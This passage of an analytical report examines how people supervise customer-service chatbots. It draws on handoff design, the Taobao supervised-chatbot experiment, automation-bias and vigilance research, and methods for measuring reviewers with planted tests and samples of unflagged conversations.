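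Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 per cent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30 per cent, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, as one would expect if better handoffs caused the improvement. The structure added almost no time to the spoken handoffs, which went from 2.4 to 2.5 minutes per patient.

The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, without a control group, and three of the nine had no significant fall in errors. The hospitals introduced the format together with training, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign. The result therefore supports the whole programme, and doesn't show that a company could reduce errors just by adding fields to a card, which is the cheapest part to copy.

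The chatbot handoffs described so far lack the last step of I-PASS. A supervisor could do something similar by typing a few words, such as "refund lamp, keep desk", before she takes over. The software could compare her words with the customer's aim as stated in the alert and ask her to look again if they differ. This would check her understanding, which the three products in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* are not known to do. It would also add a few seconds to every takeover, and if the alert stated the aim wrongly, the software would ask a supervisor who had read the conversation correctly to look again. She would also have only the card and the conversation to work from, whereas an arriving doctor can ask the colleague a question.

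### Personal data in alerts

An alert can spread personal data beyond the conversation it came from. It may appear in a shared list or a phone notification, or pass through a message channel that other programs read. Google Cloud limits this by showing a flagged conversation only to its assigned supervisor and requiring staff to have three access roles to use the monitoring desktop. Those restrictions no longer protect the alerts if a company copies them into a team chat.

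Supervisors can make most of the first decisions without knowing who the customer is. The good alert has order numbers, items and amounts but no name, address or card number. Airbnb's guidelines likewise let summaries leave out names and booking details that staff can look up in the company's own system. This is meant to keep summaries short, but it also means fewer copies of those details exist.

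Quotations are riskier, because customers type card numbers and medical details into chat windows. Software can mask a card number before it quotes the message, but medical details need more judgment. If the lamp gave the customer an electric shock and she mentions a heart condition, whoever handles the safety report needs to know, but the person correcting the refund doesn't. The shop could send the safety report and the refund to different queues and show the full conversation only to the person who accepts each alert.

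The prototype by Poser and colleagues showed past database entries about the customer, which the experts thought could help to personalise the reply, depending on the situation. In the lamp case, a note about an earlier broken delivery would be useful, but a note that the customer has complained four times this year might prejudice the supervisor, as the word "angry" might. She doesn't need the complaint count to see that the chatbot refunded the wrong item.

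## Does a person stepping in repair the conversation?

A prompt and accurate alert is worthwhile only if the person who answers it can repair the conversation. The best field evidence comes from *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, which reports a randomised experiment run in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, with 647 service agents and 680,676 chats.

### Supervising a chatbot at Taobao

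Taobao's service agents are freelancers who work remotely, usually with about three chats open at once. In May 2024, Alibaba built a chatbot on a large language model to take over some of their work. The chatbot gets only chats with a standard question, which made up 5.8 per cent of the total. More than half of these were about payments.

From 15 to 31 August, 302 of the service agents supervised the chatbot on their eligible chats and handled the rest themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The researchers measured how each group's results changed from the first half of the month, when no agent in the experiment had the chatbot.

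Two monitors follow each of Taobao's chatbot chats. One looks for wording that suggests frustration or another negative emotion. The other checks whether the customer's request has changed or moved outside the questions the chatbot can handle. When either monitor detects a problem, the software transfers the chat from the chatbot to the supervising service agent, who finishes it. This avoids the gap in which the furniture shop's chatbot cancelled the desk. Supervisors can also watch the chats and take one over before any alert.

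Alibaba pays its service agents per chat. For ordinary chats it multiplies the rate by a quality bonus, but for eligible chats it paid by volume alone. As the paper describes the scheme, a supervisor earned the same for letting the chatbot finish as for stepping in to help an angry customer.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports what Alibaba told customers about the chatbot or the takeover, but the appendix has some hints. A made-up chat opens with "Hello, you are connected to your service representative." In another example, a customer who paid 653 asks why only 598 was refunded. The chatbot apologises, then assures the customer that nothing is wrong with the refund. A service agent takes over, asks the customer to wait, and finds that the refund left out a service fee. She doesn't announce herself, and she calls the customer "Dear", as the chatbot did. The appendix also mentions customers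 who come to doubt the identity of whoever is serving them. Customers therefore probably weren't told when an agent took over, in which case some who rated those chats may have thought they were rating the chatbot.

### Shorter chats, lower ratings

Supervisors' eligible chats were about 15 per cent shorter than they would have been if a person had handled them throughout, and customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. The researchers conclude that the chatbot had little effect on whether problems were solved, but this is generous because the data are compatible with a rise of up to five points. When they repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

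The supervisors' other chats improved slightly. They were about 2 per cent shorter, and customers rated them 0.091 points higher.

To see where the ratings fell, the team sorted 11,069 of the chatbot's chats by how they ended. It paired each one with a similar chat that a service agent in the other group had handled from the start. The table shows the differences within these pairs.

| How the chat went | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
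|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical alert, then a service agent | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |
| Emotional alert, then a service agent | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Takeover on the service agent's own initiative | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (borderline) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.86 |

These lengths differ from those in the paper because it treats the coefficients of its statistical model as percentages. The model uses the logarithm of a chat's length, so a coefficient of 0.408 means that chats were e^0.408 = 1.50 times as long, or 50 per cent longer, not 40.8 per cent. Likewise, −0.646 means 48 per cent shorter, not 64.6 per cent.

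When a technical alert led a person to take over a question beyond the chatbot's abilities, the customer was about as satisfied, and about as likely to come back, as if a person had answered from the beginning, but the chat took a fifth longer.

Emotional alerts have the worst figures but account for little of the overall loss because they were so few. Weighting each group's rating by its share of chats gives an average loss of 0.45 points, close to the 0.41 from the randomised comparison. About two thirds of that loss comes from chats that neither monitor flagged and in which no supervisor stepped in. These customers were on average nearly as dissatisfied as those who set off emotional alerts, and there were four times as many of them. They didn't come back more often, so the researchers suspect that they disliked the chatbot's manner rather than its answers.

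Customers rated only 17 per cent of all chats in the experiment. They rated 23 per cent, or 446 chats, in the emotional group and its paired chats, compared with 15 to 17 per cent in the other groups. Angry customers may be more likely to leave a rating, which would make the emotional group look worse than it was.

### Did the service agents give up?

According to the researchers, results were poor after emotional alerts because the alerts came when the customer's anger had already set in, and service agents then tried less hard. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu says this is because agents know how hard it is to turn such a customer around. The team compares the agents' response to learned helplessness, in which people become passive after learning that their efforts make no difference.

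The emotional alerts came late. Judging by the paper's averages, the chatbot and the customer had exchanged messages six or seven times before an emotional alert, compared with about three times before a technical one. Customers' negative feeling was still moderate when technical alerts went off and when service agents stepped in on their own initiative.

The evidence on effort is weaker. The researchers measured what service agents did after taking over, partly by having a language model grade their messages.

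| After the takeover | Emotional alert | Technical alert | Own initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to reply | 21.0 s | 20.0 s | 18.7 s |
| Exchanges with the customer | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| Service agent's share of all exchanges | 43% | 65% | 60% |
| Messages sent | 8.9 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Seeking information (1 to 3) | 1.47 | 1.57 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.86 | 1.86 |
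| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.71 | 1.73 | 1.69 |
| Chats in which the service agent took the initiative | 44% | 58% | 57% |

The most striking difference, in the agent's share of exchanges, comes almost entirely from how late the agent joins. Suppose an agent always needs five exchanges to settle a case. Her share is 63 per cent if the chatbot has already had three exchanges and 42 per cent if it has had seven, although she does the same work in both cases. A lower share is therefore not evidence that she tried less.

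Without it, the differences are modest. After an emotional alert, service agents sent about one message fewer and replied a second or two later. The gap in reply time between emotional and technical alerts is within the margin of error. Their solutions scored slightly lower. The clearest sign of lower effort is that they took the initiative in 44 per cent of chats, compared with 57 or 58 per cent.

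Giving up is one possible reason. The service agents may also have had fewer questions left to ask and fewer solutions to offer, because after seven exchanges the chatbot has already asked for the order number and tried the standard remedy. Some of these customers may have wanted something that company policy forbids. The pay scheme may have contributed too, since agents earned nothing extra for the most exhausting chats. But they put more effort into chats with technical alerts for the same pay, so pay alone can't explain the difference. The researchers didn't ask the agents what they thought. The agents' empathy scores were about the same after every kind of alert, which is a little surprising if they had given up.

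### Angry customers compared with average ones

A more serious problem is the comparison itself, because Alibaba chose at random which service agents supervised the chatbot but not which chats set off an alert, or when. The team tried to make up for this by pairing chats matched on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the service agent's past performance, and the mood and urgency of the customer's first message.

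Chats paired in this way begin alike but may develop differently. Every chat in the emotional group turned sour at some point, while most of the chats paired with them probably didn't. The right comparison would be with chats that would also have turned sour under the chatbot, but nobody can identify those from the first message.

Suppose, for example, that one in ten customers with a certain opening message gets angry no matter who answers. Angry customers give a rating of 2 and the others give 4. The emotional group then contains only angry customers and averages 2, while the paired chats average 3.8. The comparison would show a loss of 1.8 points even if the chatbot had done no harm and the service agents had done everything possible.

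The same bias makes two of the other results more convincing. Technical alerts also single out chats that became harder than they first looked, so the comparison is biased against them, yet these chats did as well as those with a person throughout. Chats without any escalation are the ones that stayed calm, so their true loss is probably larger than the 0.86 points measured.

Takeovers that service agents start on their own initiative are harder to interpret. These takeovers had better results, which the researchers attribute to stepping in early, but the agents may have chosen customers they expected to be able to help. The fall in repeat contacts is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of half a point.

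The experiment also has the wrong baseline for a company setting an alert threshold. It compares chats that a service agent took over from the chatbot with chats that a person handled from the start, but the company needs to compare the first group with chats in which the chatbot carried on. An angry customer whose chat is taken over by an agent may end up much less satisfied than a customer who never met the chatbot, but still much more satisfied than if she had been left with it. Alibaba's figures therefore don't show whether its agents repaired enough failing conversations to justify the cost of the alerts.

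### Taking over from a chatbot that has failed

*The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarises an experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas of Harvard Business School on what happens once a person is in the conversation. They followed 138 service agents at an American meal delivery company through more than 250,000 chats, most of them in 2021. On dates the company chose at random, the agents began to receive suggested replies from software. Some of their customers had already tried a chatbot that didn't understand them.

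With the suggestions, service agents answered 22 per cent faster, and customers were in a better mood by the end, except those who had just been through a failed chatbot conversation. When these customers got a very fast reply, they suspected that they were still talking to software, and slower replies improved their mood. Altman and colleagues found that slow replies make customers more negative, so slowing down may help only when customers have reason to suspect a machine. They have good reason after a silent takeover, because the name and icon stay the same. A company could build in a pause, but it would probably do better to have the service agent write something that shows she has read the conversation. In the furniture shop, she could write, "I can see we refunded the desk when it was the lamp that broke."

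The Harvard experiment also casts doubt on the idea that an angry customer is beyond help. According to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the suggestions improved customers' mood most in the chats that began worst. The researchers checked that this wasn't just because unhappy customers have more room to improve. Service agents who received suggestions wrote more messages with empathy, information or solutions, and empathy increased the most. If Taobao's service agents did put less effort into angry customers, a good draft might reduce the effort needed to reply. The two situations differ, though, because many of the meal company's customers were upset about a delivery, and a person can apologise for that more credibly than for a long, unhelpful chat with a bot.

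Service agents were also slightly less willing to use the suggestions after a chatbot had failed, and the share they sent word for word fell by 1.8 percentage points. Zhang and Narayandas suggest that the service agents may have lost confidence in the software or may have wanted to spare the customer more machine-written text, but they can't tell which from their data.

A takeover can repair only what the service agent has the power to change. The Institute reports that mood barely improved among customers who were complaining repeatedly about the same thing. The appendices give a slightly more favourable estimate, a gain of about 0.26 points compared with 0.41 for customers who wanted to cancel a subscription, though the estimate for repeat complaints is very uncertain. In one case, a customer kept getting the wrong meals because the company had opened a new distribution centre. The service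 agent offered credits, and the customer replied that this was "not a solution". The furniture shop's supervisor could restore the desk order, but if her software hadn't let her, even a very sympathetic message would not have got the desk delivered.

A company could also leave the person in charge from the start and have the software help. Alibaba tried this at Taobao shortly before it introduced the supervised chatbot. According to Tuck School of Business, the assistant read the customer's order data and earlier messages, then drafted one message describing the problem and another proposing a solution. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment with this kind of help, in which the effect varied with the agent's skill. The weakest fifth of agents replied about 12 per cent faster. The best fifth replied about 9 per cent slower, and the share of their customers who came back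 within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. A company might well choose its best agents to rescue difficult chats, so it should let them turn the drafts off.

### One job or two?

Taobao's supervisors both watched the chatbot and served their own customers. In Exotel's design, a separate group watches the chatbot. The Alibaba researchers discuss both arrangements but tested only the first.

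They expect specialists to notice earlier when a chat is going badly and to step in more willingly. But specialists mostly see conversations that have gone wrong, and they gradually lose touch with ordinary service work. In the Tuck School of Business article, Lu doubts that anyone would want to face upset customers all day, and she suggests extra training, incentives and recognition for these specialists. Service agents in mixed roles keep their skills, but they may be busy with another customer when the chatbot starts to annoy someone.

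The argument for mixed roles rests mainly on the 0.091-point improvement in supervisors' other chats. These chats outnumber the eligible ones by sixteen to one, so the improvement raises the average rating across all chats by about 0.086 points, while the 0.412-point loss in eligible chats lowers it by about 0.024. Even if a team of specialists could completely remove the loss after emotional alerts, the average rating would rise by less than 0.005 points, because those chats are only half a per cent of the total. If the change to specialists also ended the improvement in the other chats, the average rating would fall by far more than that.

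That result depends on how much the chatbot handles. If half of all chats were eligible and the effects stayed the same, removing the loss after emotional alerts would add about 0.04 points and the improvement elsewhere would add about 0.045, so the two arrangements would perform about equally well. Chatbots have improved a great deal since 2024, and a company using a current one may be closer to this case than to Taobao's.

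The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The researchers attribute it to attention, because a supervisor had as many chats open as other service agents but could concentrate on her own while the chatbot handled the typing in the rest. Their measurements fit this, although the changes are small. Supervisors spent six seconds less away from each of their own chats, where the average time away is about three and a half minutes. The quality bonus may have contributed, because it applied only to supervisors' own chats. A supervisor can neglect a chatbot's customer for a while without anyone noticing, but her own customers are left waiting if she neglects them.

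If attention is the reason, a company could get the benefit without mixed roles by employing specialist supervisors and giving everyone else slightly fewer chats at a time. This would cost money, but so does having supervisors who are already handling three conversations when an alert arrives.

Stepping in could also affect the agents themselves. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas (2025) asked agents at the meal delivery company to rate their mood every day on a seven-point scale. The suggested replies were available only in chat. Mood rose by about two points among agents who worked only in chat after they got the software. It fell by about one point among those who also answered phone calls or emails, and the fall came on days when they had to work without the software. Zhang and Narayandas think the easier work changed what agents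 expected of the rest. Getting help with drafting replies is different from supervising a chatbot, but agents who alternate between calm chats that a chatbot is handling and furious ones that it couldn't resolve could feel a similar contrast.

The software also made very positive moods less common. In interviews, service agents said they found it rewarding to solve a customer's problem, and Zhang and Narayandas suspect that clicking on suggestions took away some of that reward. A specialist who gets only the hard cases would have plenty of problems to solve, but whether that is rewarding probably depends on how many arrive early enough to be solved.

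### How to test an earlier alert

Earlier alerts would plausibly save more conversations, and a company with enough customers could test this directly. It would need a monitor that updates a score for each conversation as it proceeds, and two score thresholds for alerting an agent. The lower threshold might be reached when a customer first corrects the chatbot, and the higher one when the customer is openly angry.

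When a conversation crosses the lower threshold, the software randomly assigns it to one of two equal groups. In the first group, it alerts a service agent at once. In the second, it alerts an agent only if the conversation crosses the higher threshold. The company then compares all the conversations in the two groups, including those that calmed down by themselves. Comparing only those that ended in anger would repeat the problem in the Alibaba comparison, because an early alert might have kept some conversations from ending that way, which would leave them out of the comparison.

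Such a test needs many conversations, because most customers who correct a chatbot once never become angry. Suppose one in four conversations that cross the lower threshold would later cross the higher one, and an early alert lowers repeat contact among those by six percentage points. The difference across all conversations in the test would then be only 1.5 points. At Taobao's repeat contact rate of 43 per cent, the company would need about 34,000 conversations for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If a quarter of eligible chats cross the lower threshold, it would need about 137,000 eligible chats to get them. The 302 supervisors in the experiment would have taken around 200 days to handle that many, while Taobao's whole workforce of 38,000, which got the chatbot the day after the experiment ended, would have taken about two days.

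The test should mainly measure whether customers contact the company again and whether company records show that the refund or delivery went through. Unlike ratings, both measures are available for every customer. The company should also count staff time. There are more early alerts than late ones, and if they keep supervisors busy, customers in the late-alert half of the test will also wait longer. This would make early alerts look better than they are. Assigning some whole teams to early alerts and others to late ones would reveal this effect.

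For low-stakes questions, the company could add a third group in which the chatbot continues without alerting an agent unless the customer asks for a person. This would measure how many failing conversations takeovers repair, which the company needs to know to apply the cost rule.

A second step could randomly assign each late alert to either the service agent who was supervising the chat or a specialist whose pay depends on how well they repair the conversation. If specialists did no better with the late alerts, the delay would more likely be the problem, and the company should spend on a monitor that detects trouble sooner. If they did much better, Taobao's angry customers may have been easier to win back than its service agents believed.

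## How good is the human review, and how can it be measured?

An alert can arrive early and still achieve nothing because the supervisor reviews the conversation badly. Her review can fail in four ways.

| Failure | In the furniture shop | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She doesn't look | She is busy with another chat, reads "customer angry about a refund" on the card and dismisses it unopened | Fewer alerts, or more time for each |
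| She looks and misses the fault | She reads the chat and finds a refund and an apology, but doesn't notice that the refund was for the desk | Better evidence on the card, or training |
| She sees it and agrees with the chatbot anyway | She notices that the customer wrote "lamp", but assumes the chatbot looked up the right order | Making up her mind before she reads the chatbot's version |
| She sees it and can't act | She knows the desk should go out today, but only the warehouse can restore the order, and nobody there answers | Permission to restore orders herself |

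All four look the same in a log that records only whether someone acknowledged the alert. A manager has to find out which one is happening, because training won't help a supervisor who lacks permission to restore an order.

Correcting a fault matters as much as spotting it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags errors in American food benefit payments for staff to correct. Seventeen jurisdictions met their target for errors when either the software flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, instead of 80, or staff corrected 60 per cent of the flagged errors, instead of 80.

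### Confident and wrong

The closest experiment to a supervisor's task comes from programming, where people increasingly check work done by software. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short tasks each, in which they had to check a coding assistant's code before handing it in. In two of the tasks, the code had a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied automatic checks missed. The participants knew that those checks covered only basic functions.

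In one task, the code had to calculate a customer's balance from approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The assistant's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal it, nor would testing a cancelled charge.

Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

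Participants relied on the automatic checks alone in only six of these failures. In 28, they did more, but their checks could not have exposed the defect: some reran the example, some asked the assistant to check its own work, and some tested for a different problem. In five, they produced a result that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A supervisor who only rereads the chat is doing the equivalent of rerunning the example. She can confirm that the chatbot announced a refund, but she has to open the payment records to see which item it was for.

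The share of missed defects would differ with other tasks, since participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 per cent in the hardest. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent and the six beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI tools made no measurable difference. A company choosing supervisors should probably look for people who know its orders and refunds well, even if they have never worked with a chatbot.

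Participants also became less careful soon after seeing an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds for supervisors, a few false alarms in a row could make them careless about the next alert.

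### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine suggests without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A supervisor makes the first error when she sends a voucher because the card recommends one, and the second when she ignores a troubled chat in her list because it has no warning.

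In a large experiment on the first kind, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors. Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to click. The extra work made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless corrections. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher than that of the other group, at 68 per cent compared with 66.

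The same thing could happen with alerts. If a supervisor can dismiss an alert with one click but has to fill in a form to take over, she will probably take over less often, including when she should.

Participants who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. People caught 82 per cent of the misspelt numbers but only 31 per cent of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. By analogy, a supervisor would catch a 400-euro refund for a 40-euro lamp more easily than a chatbot's misreading of the returns policy.

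Experiments like this one may exaggerate the problem, because their participants have little stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four used specialists doing realistic tasks. Three of the nine also did, and they found much weaker effects.

Evidence from working service agents is mixed. In the Alibaba experiment on drafted replies, *Generative AI in Action* compares suggestions that matched the chat's issue category with those that didn't. The weakest fifth of agents used 40.4 per cent of the matching suggestions and 37.0 per cent of the mismatched ones, while the best fifth used 19.7 and 15.5 per cent. The agents clearly didn't accept everything, but the mismatch made little difference to their choices. A suggestion from the wrong category can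 still be usable, so these figures don't show how often agents accepted a bad one.

*Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research which found that people rely less on wrong advice when they have to decide before seeing it. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order with twelve experienced teachers and tutors, who rated teaching videos before seeing software's ratings of them. The researchers had replaced some of the software's ratings with wrong ones. The experts objected to 44 per cent of the wrong ratings and 10 per cent of the sound ones. They changed their own scores in 21 per cent of the cases with a planted error. Dong and colleagues describe this as noticing problems without revising, but an expert who rejects a wrong rating should keep her own. The study had no group that saw the software's ratings first, so it can't show how much the order helped. A shop whose supervisors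 type the customer's aim before taking over a chat could use the same order by hiding the suggested next step until they have typed it.

### Looking for something rare

Supervisors who watch running chats also have to stay alert when nothing happens. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace research on this to laboratory studies that Mackworth published in 1948. People watching a simulated radar display for occasional signals became markedly less accurate within half an hour, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, though researchers still disagree about its cause. Answering separate alerts is more varied than watching a radar screen, so a supervisor's attention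 may last longer.

People also miss more cases when those cases are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When one image in ten was cancerous, and the students knew this, they missed 51 per cent of the cancerous cells. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

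Taking the majority view of several people made accuracy worse. If each of three people has a 49 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are right is 0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51, or 48.5 per cent. Adding more people lowers that chance further.

At the company with 10,000 conversations a day, about 30 per cent of the alerts are for conversations that need a person, so the supervisors who answer them see plenty of real problems. Anyone who checks the conversations without an alert will come across very few real problems and is more likely to miss them.

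### Figures that reward poor reviews

The figures a customer service manager already has can make a bad supervisor look good. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) applies Goodhart's law to sales and service conversations. Under this law, when people work to improve a substitute measure, it can stop tracking what it was meant to represent.

Judging agents by how quickly they close alerts rewards haste. In the programming study, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is time spent fixing the code, but a manager who ranked participants by speed would still have placed those who missed the defect above those who caught it.

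The containment rate is higher when supervisors ignore alerts. If nobody else joined a chat, containment would be 96 per cent if supervisors took over all 400 conversations with a correct alert, and 100 per cent if they ignored every alert.

Measuring supervisors by how often they agree with the monitor rewards them for approving alerts without reading them. If 30 per cent of alerts are correct, a supervisor who confirmed every alert would score 100 per cent, while one who judged every alert correctly would score 30 per cent. Simple accuracy is no better, because a supervisor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 70 per cent of the time. For rare events, *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in medical laboratories, recommends reporting precision, the share of events missed and the amount of manual review.

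Pay can also encourage supervisors to rush. Taobao's supervisors earned a fixed rate for each supervised chat, whatever its quality. Under a similar scheme for alerts, a supervisor who spent four minutes reading each one would get through 15 an hour. One who skimmed each in a minute would get through 60 and earn four times as much. Paying extra for takeovers would encourage needless ones. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing, provided that managers don't set targets for the number of alerts reviewed. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy, but it had no measurable effect. The bonus was 75 pence for the top tenth of participants, so a larger or more attainable one might work better.

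### Planted tests

A company can measure its supervisors' judgement by putting old conversations with known faults into the alert queue. The supervisor handles each test like any other alert. After she takes over the conversation or dismisses the alert, the software tells her that it was a test and whether she was right.

The tests should include faultless conversations as well. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a falling catch rate can mean either that people have become worse at telling faults from non-faults or that they now want more evidence before they respond. Suppose a supervisor catches 80 per cent of the faults in her first hour and wrongly interrupts 10 per cent of the good chats. By the third hour she catches only 60 per cent. A standard measure of her ability to tell them apart is

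*d′* = *z*(share of faults caught) − *z*(share of good chats interrupted)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. In the first hour, *d′* is 2.1. If she still interrupts 10 per cent of the good chats in the third hour, it has fallen to 1.5, and she may need a break. If she interrupts only 3 per cent, it is still 2.1. She recognises faults as well as before but has become reluctant to step in, perhaps because takeovers are a nuisance.

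Tests can also change how people work. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, 290 people sorted images of blood cells, some of which were tests with immediate feedback. One in five of the other images showed cancerous cells. When one in five test images did too, people missed 35 to 40 per cent of the cancerous cells among the other images. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, people missed fewer but mistook more healthy cells for cancerous ones. A company that wants fewer misses could therefore raise the share of tests that contain a fault and accept more needless takeovers. In the programming study, participants learned their results after three tasks. They fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects before that and 51 per cent afterwards. The feedback may have helped, although practice may explain some of the gain.

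Planted faults may not resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Together the systems found 93, and the seven that all of them missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. According to *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, people also find omissions difficult because they have to recognise that something is absent. A shop's tests should therefore include a chatbot that never mentions the deadline for returning the desk as well as one that refunds the wrong item.

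Each supervisor's score will be very imprecise. If the company plants 27 tests a day, each of its 20 supervisors gets about 27 in a month of 20 working days. Even if every test contains a fault, a supervisor who catches 19 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 52 to 84 per cent. Pooling the tests across the team gives a much better estimate of the team's catch rate. A fault that nearly everyone misses is a reason to redesign the card.

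### A second opinion, and a look at the records

To learn what happened to real customers, which planted tests can't show, a second person can review a sample of real alerts. She shouldn't see the first verdict, because knowing it would make her more likely to agree. The sample should include plenty of dismissed alerts, because needless takeovers show up in the logs but a wrongly dismissed alert looks the same as a rightly dismissed one. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), on automated code review, quotes a similar warning that a wrong comment wastes a few seconds of attention, but nobody learns of the loss when someone deletes a correct one.

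The second reviewer can be wrong as well. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 answers from an AI application and agreed on 83 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects this for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was only 0.36, which implies that the two reviewers would have agreed about 74 per cent of the time by chance. Reviewers who approve most of what they see will usually agree, even if neither reads carefully.

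Rating scales are also hard to apply consistently. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) had three people meet to align their standards and then rate 209 recordings from a customer support voice system. On speech clarity, one rater's average was 3.74 out of 5 and another's was 4.85. A supervisor's score could therefore depend heavily on who checks her work. Narrow questions, such as "Which item should the shop have refunded?", leave raters less room to differ.

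Two independent reviews also allow a rough estimate of how many faults both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 faults in a set of conversations, the second finds 28, and 20 are on both lists. The second found two thirds of the first one's faults. If she also found two thirds of all the faults, there are 42 in total. Together the two found 38, so they missed about four. The real number is probably higher, because each reviewer is more likely to miss a fault that the other missed.

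A program can check some outcomes without a second reviewer, such as whether the refund went out after a takeover and whether the customer came back. People who check refunds presumably need access to records too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had no human reviewers, but it tested a language model that checked drafts against company accounts, looking up one line at a time. The model caught none of the faulty drafts with no lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine.

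### The conversations nobody flagged

The company with 10,000 conversations a day has 8,650 without an alert. Someone has to read a random sample of these to find out how many needed a person. Suppose she reads 300 and finds four that did. That is 1.3 per cent, which suggests the monitor missed about 115 that day.

The reader found only four faults, so the estimate is imprecise. The exact binomial method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.36 to 3.4 per cent, or about 31 to 292 missed conversations. With 400 correct alerts, the best estimate of recall is 400 / (400 + 115), or 78 per cent, but the interval runs from 58 to 93 per cent. The sample is therefore too small to show whether the monitor is excellent or poor. Even if the reader had found no faults, the monitor could still have missed about 86 conversations.

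If she read 1,200 conversations and found 16 that needed a person, the interval for recall would narrow to between 68 and 86 per cent. At four minutes each, the reading would take 80 hours instead of 20. The company could spread the work over a month by reading 60 a day, as long as it didn't change the monitor in the meantime.

A smaller sample is enough for a pass-or-fail question. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts assessed 722 segments of conversations with a customer support chatbot and found critical errors in 0.7 per cent, with an interval of 0.3 to 1.6 per cent. The sample was easily large enough to show that the rate was below the limit of 5 per cent.

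These intervals account only for sampling error and assume that the reader recognises every fault. She probably won't, because faults turn up in only about one conversation in 75. If she misses half, as the students did with one cancerous cell in ten, the sample contains eight conversations that needed a person. The monitor would then have missed about 231, and its recall would be 63 per cent. Mixing known faulty conversations into her pile would show how many she misses and make faults less rare in what she reads. The count of 400 correct alerts also needs checking, because it comes from supervisors, who may have wrongly dismissed some correct alerts.

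Even with better software, staff still need to review a sample of unflagged cases, because some faults leave no sign that a monitor could detect. In the food benefit simulation, 21 jurisdictions met the target when the software flagged every error it could detect and staff reviewed only flagged cases. The number rose to 27 when staff also reviewed unflagged cases.

### Measuring people without spying on them

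The table shows what a modest programme would cost the company each day, at four minutes per conversation.

| Method | Staff time a day | What it means for the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 27 planted tests | 1.8 hours | Any angry customer might be a fake |
| Second review of 60 alerts | 4 hours | A colleague with more time judges what she did in a rush |
| Checks against the records | Almost none once a programmer has set them up | Her results depend partly on the warehouse |
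| Reading 60 conversations without an alert | 4 hours | Very little, because this mainly tests the monitor |

That adds nearly ten hours, or about 8 per cent, to the 120 staff hours the supervisors already work. Planted tests also take time away from customers, because a supervisor who is busy with a test can't answer a real alert. Running tests only in quiet hours would avoid this but would probably make the team look better than it is.

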